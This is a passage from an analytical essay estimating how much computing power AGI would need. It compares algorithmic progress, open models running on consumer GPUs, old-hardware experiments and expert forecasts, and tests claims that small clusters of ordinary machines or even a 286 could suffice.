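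The most pessimistic assumption is that the cluster gains only from changes that work equally well at every scale. In the reconstruction by Gundlach and colleagues, these changes raised computing efficiency 2.6-fold over 11 years, or about 9% a year. At that rate, a 190-fold gain would take 60 years. This is surely too pessimistic, because the 2.6-fold figure leaves out better data and all later training. Qwen3 already achieved a saving of about a hundredfold relative to Grok 4, with a computing budget only twice what the cluster could supply in a year at peak speed.

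The evidence for the scale effect is limited, because the largest transformer in the experiments had 29 million parameters and the extrapolation covers several orders of magnitude. LSTMs might also do better at large scale if researchers tuned them as carefully as transformers. Still, the result is a good reason not to project past rates of progress far ahead. The growing advantage of transformers over LSTMs makes progress look exponential, but current models are already transformers and cannot gain from that switch again.

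Gundlach and colleagues also point out that a group testing an idea on only a few cards may discard it if it pays off only at large scale. Small experiments did show the transformer's advantage, but not its full extent, so a small group could have discovered the transformer and still underestimated it.

### Models that run on gaming cards

In August 2025, Epoch AI found that one RTX 5090, which costs less than $2,500, could run open models that matched the best models of 6 to 12 months earlier. Memory is the main constraint, and Epoch AI limited its comparison for this card to models with up to about 40 billion parameters.

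Scores from 2026 give a similar lag of 11 months. Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 Flash, the hosted version of a model with 35 billion parameters, came out in February 2026 and scores 144.9 on the ECI. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best model of March 2025, scores 144.6 in Epoch AI's list of leading models. The margins of error on both scores are large enough to change the lag by several months.

Larger open models are closer to the frontier. Since January 2026, the best of them have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months, according to Epoch AI. These models don't fit on one graphics card. Kimi K2.5 has about a trillion parameters, which take up about 500 GB even at half a byte each. That would fill 21 RTX 4090s. A hobbyist club could afford that many, and a model can run across several machines even over slow links.

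If someone builds an AGI that resembles current language models, and these lags persist, a small cluster of ordinary machines could run an equivalent within a year or so. But the lags were observed in models that are not AGIs, and an AGI might need more memory than any of them.

### Old tasks and old machines

The cost of training a language model as good as GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, has fallen roughly 600-fold in seven years, or 2.5-fold a year, partly because chips have improved. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy estimates that training GPT-2 originally cost about $43,000. In early 2026 he reported training a model of the same quality for about $73, in about three hours on eight H100s. One RTX 4090 could do the same work in about two weeks.

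Karpathy used modern training methods to retrain a 1989 network that reads handwritten digits. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues recount that this reduced its error rate by 60% without making it any larger. The retrained network takes no more computation to run than the original.

IBM needed a special-purpose supercomputer to beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. In *Measuring hardware overhang* (2020), Michael Hippke estimated that Stockfish 8, a free program from 2016, would have played at Kasparov's level on a desktop PC from 1994. However, Stockfish's developers choose improvements by playing enormous numbers of test games on volunteers' computers, so people with 1994 PCs might not have been able to develop the program, even though their machines could have run it.

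Johannes Fichte and colleagues ran a similar test on actual old machines, using SAT solvers, which are programs that work out whether a logical formula can be true. They ran solvers from 2019 on hardware from about 1999, and solvers from the early 2000s on hardware from 2019. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues report that the two combinations solved a similar number of problems, so twenty years of better programs helped about as much as twenty years of better chips. Chess and logic are narrow tasks with exact rules, and better programs could reduce the computing power needed for general intelligence by less or more than they did for these tasks.

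### What equal scores leave out

A small model can match an older large one on tests and still be less useful. Epoch AI warns that developers of small open models are more likely to optimise them for particular benchmarks, so the lag in real use may be longer than the lag in test scores. *How far behind are open models?* compared public tests with private ones, which developers cannot train on, and found that public tests understate the gap between open and closed models by almost a factor of two. If the same correction applies to models on a single card, their lag grows from 11 months to nearly two years. Some of the outside companies that run the open models may run them badly, which could account for part of the gap on private tests.

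The lag also varies by task. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts it at six to seven months for cyber tasks and about seven months for a test of visual reasoning about furniture assembly.

Models have sometimes scored well on benchmarks long before they were put to practical use. DeepSeek's R1, an open model from January 2025, caused a stir because it seemed to match the best closed models. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) claims that nobody used R1 for economically valuable work, which is an exaggeration. By August 2026, according to the paper, newer open models such as GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 could do many of the coding tasks behind Anthropic's rapid revenue growth. On this account, open models took about a year and a half to go from matching closed models' scores to being comparably useful.

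### Rising budgets at the frontier

The compute needed for a given result is falling, but the largest training runs have grown about fivefold a year, so a cluster of fixed size would fall further behind the best systems. If that compute falls sixfold each year, the cluster would lag the best model of 2025 by 2.9 years and the best model of 2026 by 3.8 years, because the later training run is five times larger.

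This growth may not last. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown only about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Epoch AI's newsletter also describes a year in which models improved without much growth in training compute, and gives better data as the more likely reason.

Developers spend more on running their models too. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the price of reaching a given score on difficult tests fell 5- to 10-fold a year, but that much of the progress on these tests was possible only with more expensive models. Some of the fall in price came from cheaper chips and competition between sellers. The paper estimates that better methods alone cut the price about threefold a year, as *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* notes.

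Tasks near the limit of what models can do are still expensive in 2026. GPT-6 Astra's attempt at the ARC-AGI-3 games cost $26,000. In another experiment, GLM 5.3 turned published security fixes for Firefox into working attacks before users had received the fixes, and Epoch AI estimates that each attack cost roughly $1,000. If a gaming card rents for 40 cents an hour, $1,000 would rent one for more than three months. A person with a few cards might be able to run such a model and still wait weeks for a result that a company gets in a day.

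Developers chose to use this much compute, and the task may require much less. A company with billions in revenue can profit from a slightly better model even if it costs ten times as much to train. Developers also train models for longer than is efficient, because a small model with extra training is cheaper to run for millions of customers. Epoch AI found that recent open models had trained on 20 times as much data per parameter as would give the best result for a fixed amount of training compute. Someone who wanted a single working system would have no reason to do this. The compute used to train a frontier model is therefore an upper bound on what its abilities require, and judging by Qwen3, the bound for Grok 4 was about a hundred times too high.

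But at least some of the frontier companies' spending helps other developers, who can see from the resulting models what is possible and use them to generate training data. If every developer had been limited to a thousand gaming cards, cheap models as good as Qwen3 might have taken much longer to appear.

### Goertzel's supercomputer network

Goertzel once planned to run Novamente on a network of commodity PCs, but in 2024 his company SingularityNET announced a network of supercomputers for training and running AGI systems. Live Science's *New supercomputing network could lead to AGI, scientists hope* lists data-centre chips among the planned equipment, including Nvidia's H200 and GB200. The company expected to finish the first machine by the end of 2024 or early 2025.

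Goertzel told Live Science that his group's methods, which combine neural networks with symbolic reasoning, need somewhat less data, processing and energy than standard deep networks, but that "we still need significant supercomputing facilities". He wanted the machine to support a move from learning on large amounts of data to multi-step reasoning, constantly changing models of the world, and continuous learning. SingularityNET built the network for OpenCog Hyperon, its software framework for AGI.

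Goertzel's change of plan is evidence against the stronger versions of the claim, since he had good reason to prefer cheap hardware if he thought it was enough. The evidence is fairly weak, because SingularityNET also had a commercial reason to build the machine. It planned to give customers access in exchange for its digital tokens. His stated reasons also concern the whole programme of building and training AGI, so a finished system might still be able to run on a few PCs.

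## What experts have forecast and how far they disagree

Goertzel's later plans called for larger machines, but other experts still expect AGI to run on very small ones. Their estimates differ by a factor of up to three billion, partly because the estimates are for different levels of ability.

### The forecasts on one scale

Yudkowsky's guesses are the lowest. In a late 2021 conversation, the AI researcher Richard Ngo asked him how much people could gain on existing hardware by improving algorithms. Yudkowsky guessed that a superintelligent programmer could get general intelligence to run on a 286, and that people could get it to run on a 1995 home computer if they had a century or more to work on it. A 90 megahertz Pentium, a common chip in 1995, performs at most about 10⁸ FLOP/s, roughly a millionth of what an RTX 4090 can do.

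In October 2025 Karpathy told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that in 20 years people might have very productive conversations with a "cognitive core" of about a billion parameters, which would reason well but look up many facts. He argues that current models are so large mainly because they memorise the internet, most of which is rubbish. At two operations per parameter for each token, the core would need 2 × 10¹¹ FLOP/s to produce 100 tokens a second, which a desktop processor could supply. Patel thought the core might be smaller still, since an open model with 20 billion parameters already beat the original GPT-4, and Karpathy had no firm reason for stopping at a billion.

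Karpathy's estimate is only for running the core. He expects developers to distil it from a much better model, which someone would first have to train. Being a good conversation partner is also a lower bar than doing the full range of intellectual work.

Forecasters on a 2019 Metaculus question, which asks how much computing power it will take to match human mental ability, expect AGI to need far more. Their median was 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s in early 2023, the peak speed of about 3,600 RTX 4090s. By autumn 2025 it had fallen to 1.6 × 10¹⁷, or about 1,900 cards. The middle half of the combined forecast ran from 3.5 × 10¹⁴ to 5.4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s, or 4 to 650,000 cards.

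The Metaculus median was already 1.6 × 10¹⁷ in September 2024, and it was 1.1 × 10¹⁷ that November. This stability is weak evidence that the estimate is right, because the number of forecasters rose only from 108 to 126 between early 2023 and autumn 2025, and many of them may never have revised their answers.

Aguirre wrote the question, short-titled *How many FLOPS for human-level AGI*, to gather estimates. It also covers three different achievements: a full brain emulation, a machine that passes a strong Turing test, and a computer system that matches human intelligence in some other way. A forecaster who expects an emulation first should give a much higher number than one who expects a new algorithm. In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, Byrnes calls the early 2023 median too high by a factor of at least 3,000. He speculates that some forecasters assumed no important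 new algorithms would be found before AGI.

*Thoughts on Hardware limits to Prevent AGI*, a 2023 essay, assesses which computers are too weak to run a dangerous AGI. It rules out the Commodore 64, a 1982 home computer, because a vocabulary of 20,000 words would not fit uncompressed into its 64 kilobytes of memory. It considers the Cray-1, a 1975 supercomputer with 1.6 × 10⁸ FLOP/s, probably too weak, and IBM's Watson, with 8 × 10¹³ FLOP/s in 2011, probably powerful enough. The essay says Watson could have trained LaMDA, a Google chatbot model that it considers close to AGI, in under a year. That estimate counts only one of the 1,024 chips Google used. Watson would have needed about 140 years at peak speed, so the comparison doesn't show that such a machine could train an AGI.

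The table puts these forecasts beside Carlsmith's estimate for Open Philanthropy. Yudkowsky named a machine and Karpathy named a model size, so their FLOP/s figures are conversions. Cotra forecast the total FLOP of a training run, so those forecasts don't belong on this scale.

| Forecast | Ability | Running or training | FLOP/s | RTX 4090s at peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky, 2021 | AGI, after a century or more of research | Running | about 10⁸ | about a millionth |
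| Karpathy, 2025 | Productive conversation, with facts looked up | Running | about 2 × 10¹¹ | 0.002 |
| *Thoughts on Hardware limits to Prevent AGI*, 2023 | AGI that could escape human control | Both | probably 8 × 10¹³ | about 1 |
| Byrnes, 2023 | Science at von Neumann's level | Running | 10¹⁴ or less | about 1 or fewer |
| Carlsmith, 2020 | The tasks a human brain can do | Running | 10¹⁵ | 12 |
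| Metaculus, 2025 | Emulation, strong Turing test or human parity | Running | 1.6 × 10¹⁷ | 1,900 |
| Metaculus, early 2023 | The same | Running | 3 × 10¹⁷ | 3,600 |

### Why Yudkowsky expects so little

Yudkowsky thinks people usually gain much more by switching to a different algorithm than by running the same one more efficiently. Ngo had cited OpenAI's image-recognition study, Cotra's main source on algorithmic progress, which found that training compute fell 44-fold over seven years. If an AGI at first needed 10¹⁴ FLOP/s to run, and this fell at the same rate, it would reach 10⁸ after about 26 years, well within a century of research. But the study measured training on one narrow task, and the calculation assumes that an AGI can run on as little as 10⁸ FLOP/s, which is the point in dispute.

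He also doubts that training huge networks will remain the dominant method for another 10 or 20 years, and expects a change as large as the start of modern deep learning, which he dates to about 2006. Ngo was sceptical because he thought neural networks had improved fairly continuously for decades. If Ngo is right, there is less historical reason to expect a sudden fall in hardware requirements.

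Yudkowsky's other argument is that biology is inefficient. He estimates that the brain uses about a million times the minimum energy that physics allows for its computation. In *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom*, Cannell calls Yudkowsky's key assumptions mostly wrong and denies that an AGI could be so much more efficient than a brain. However, the brain's energy use per operation doesn't determine how many operations intelligence needs. The brain could waste energy without wasting operations, and a better algorithm might need fewer operations even if the brain were close to the physical minimum.

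### Whether a 286 could see or remember enough

One objection to the 286 is that it is too slow to process video. A simple edge filter performs nine multiplications and nine additions on each pixel. On a 12.5 megahertz 286, a multiplication takes 13 clock cycles and an addition takes 7, so each pixel takes 180 cycles and a grey image of 320 by 240 pixels takes 1.1 seconds. A robot that needed three such images to work out where a ball was going would need 3.3 seconds to filter them, and the ball would land before it finished.

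A careful programmer would process only some of the pixels, though. Checking one pixel in 16 reduces the time to 0.07 seconds, and once the program has found the ball, it can search only a small area around it. People, too, see sharply only near the centre of their view. An AGI that worked entirely with text would need no video, so this objection applies mainly to robots.

Byrnes's objection about memory is harder to avoid. A 286 can address only 16 MB, and he suspects that this is too little to hold enough knowledge about a complicated world. His first estimate of what an adult brain stores, 10 GB, is about 600 times as much. A program could recalculate some things instead of storing them, but Byrnes thinks the 286 is probably too slow for that.

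This objection also applies to a home computer from 1995, which usually had no more than 16 MB of memory. Its hard disk might hold a gigabyte, a tenth of Byrnes's estimate, and reading all of it would take minutes. Nobody has proved that human-level thought needs gigabytes of knowledge, so Yudkowsky could still be right. But he hasn't explained how the knowledge would fit, and his general arguments for better algorithms equally support a much weaker claim, such as that an RTX 4090 would be enough, which has 1,500 times as much memory as the largest 286.

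### Short programs and small experiments

Some researchers expect the program for AGI to be short. John Carmack, the programmer behind the game *Doom*, said in a 2022 interview that it would probably have tens of thousands of lines, few enough for one person to write. Chollet's lab, Ndea, is working on a system that builds a program for each new problem from a library of reusable parts. According to The Decoder, the system would add new parts to the library as it solved more problems, much as DreamCoder does, and so would need little extra training for unfamiliar tasks.

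A short program can still need a very large computer. *Thoughts on Hardware limits to Prevent AGI* guesses that 64 kilobytes of machine code would be more than enough for a program that trains and runs a transformer. Similar code can train a toy model on a PC or a frontier model in a data centre. If the program for AGI is short, a small group has a better chance of writing it but may not be able to afford the training.

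Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, has made a similar case about experiments. In a November 2025 interview he pointed out that AlexNet, the network that succeeded on ImageNet in 2012, took only two graphics processors. No experiment in the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer used more than 64. Training that paper's largest model took 2.3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP by the paper's estimate, an amount an RTX 4090 could perform in about three days at peak speed.

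This is good evidence that a single decisive experiment can take little compute. But the compute needed for a discovery also includes all the failed experiments, many of them by other groups, and nobody has added those up. Sutskever claimed only that research does not need the largest computers, not that a commodity cluster could train the finished system. He also has a commercial reason to make this claim, since his company has less computing power than its largest rivals.

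### Sutton's case for scale

Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, argued in his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson* that general methods that can use more and more computation eventually do better than methods that build in human knowledge of the task. He pointed to chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision, where researchers first tried building in such knowledge. This history counts against AGI designs that rely on hand-built knowledge to make up for weak hardware.

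Sutton's examples do not show the minimum computing power for any of these tasks. IBM needed a supercomputer to beat Kasparov, but a later program could probably have matched him on a PC from 1994. In chess, at least, success on large machines came before efficient programs. If general intelligence follows the same pattern, a small computer may eventually run an AGI that required a larger one to develop.

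Sutton does not think larger language models are enough either. In a 2025 interview he argued they are the wrong starting point, because they imitate what people write instead of learning from the results of their own actions. He expects systems that learn from experience to overtake them, and sees this as another possible case of his lesson. His position supports using large amounts of computation in general, but not the view that today's methods need only more of it.

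### The record of "hardware is already enough"

In 2002 Voss called existing technology adequate for AGI. In 2014 a defender of Goertzel's CogPrime design claimed in an online discussion that all the components were known, and that a few competent people could build an AGI on commodity hardware in a few years. When a sceptic objected that people had been making such predictions for half a century, the defender replied that all the pieces of Bitcoin had also existed for ten years before anyone combined them. But the defender also wanted to replace CogPrime's logic engine and rewrite its software. Neither Voss's project nor CogPrime has produced an AGI.

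Such projects can fail because the design is wrong or the schedule is too short, even if the hardware is powerful enough. Suppose you think there is a 50% chance that a PC is enough, and that if it is, a typical project has a 5% chance of finding a working design. One failed project should lower your 50% only to 49%, and ten independent failures should lower it to 37%.

By the same calculation, one failure should move someone who was 80% sure of the design much further, from a 50% probability that a PC is enough to 17%, unless they admit they were overconfident about the design. So people who said that only a few years of engineering remained can't dismiss the failure as uninformative. They were wrong about the design, the schedule or the hardware, and more likely about one of the first two, because nobody had shown that any of the designs worked.

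*Thoughts on Hardware limits to Prevent AGI* uses past failures to build an AGI to estimate how much computing power one needs. Almost any programmer since 2000 has had as much computing power as a Cray-1, and the essay takes the lack of an AGI as a sign that such machines are probably too weak. But it also says that machines like Watson had been powerful enough for over a decade. It explains the lack of an AGI on those machines partly by how little people knew about AI, which could also explain the lack of one on machines like the Cray-1.

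Failed projects can't show that a suitable program doesn't exist, however many there are. That would take a proof that general intelligence needs more computation or memory than the machine has, and nobody has one, except perhaps for tiny machines like the Commodore 64. A single working system would confirm the claim that a suitable program exists. Nobody could have refuted that claim by now even if it were false, so the lack of a refutation is no evidence for it. Byrnes's forecast is easier to check than Yudkowsky's, because Byrnes expects AGI to run on a gaming PC within about three years of people learning how to build it, while Yudkowsky allows up to a thousand years.
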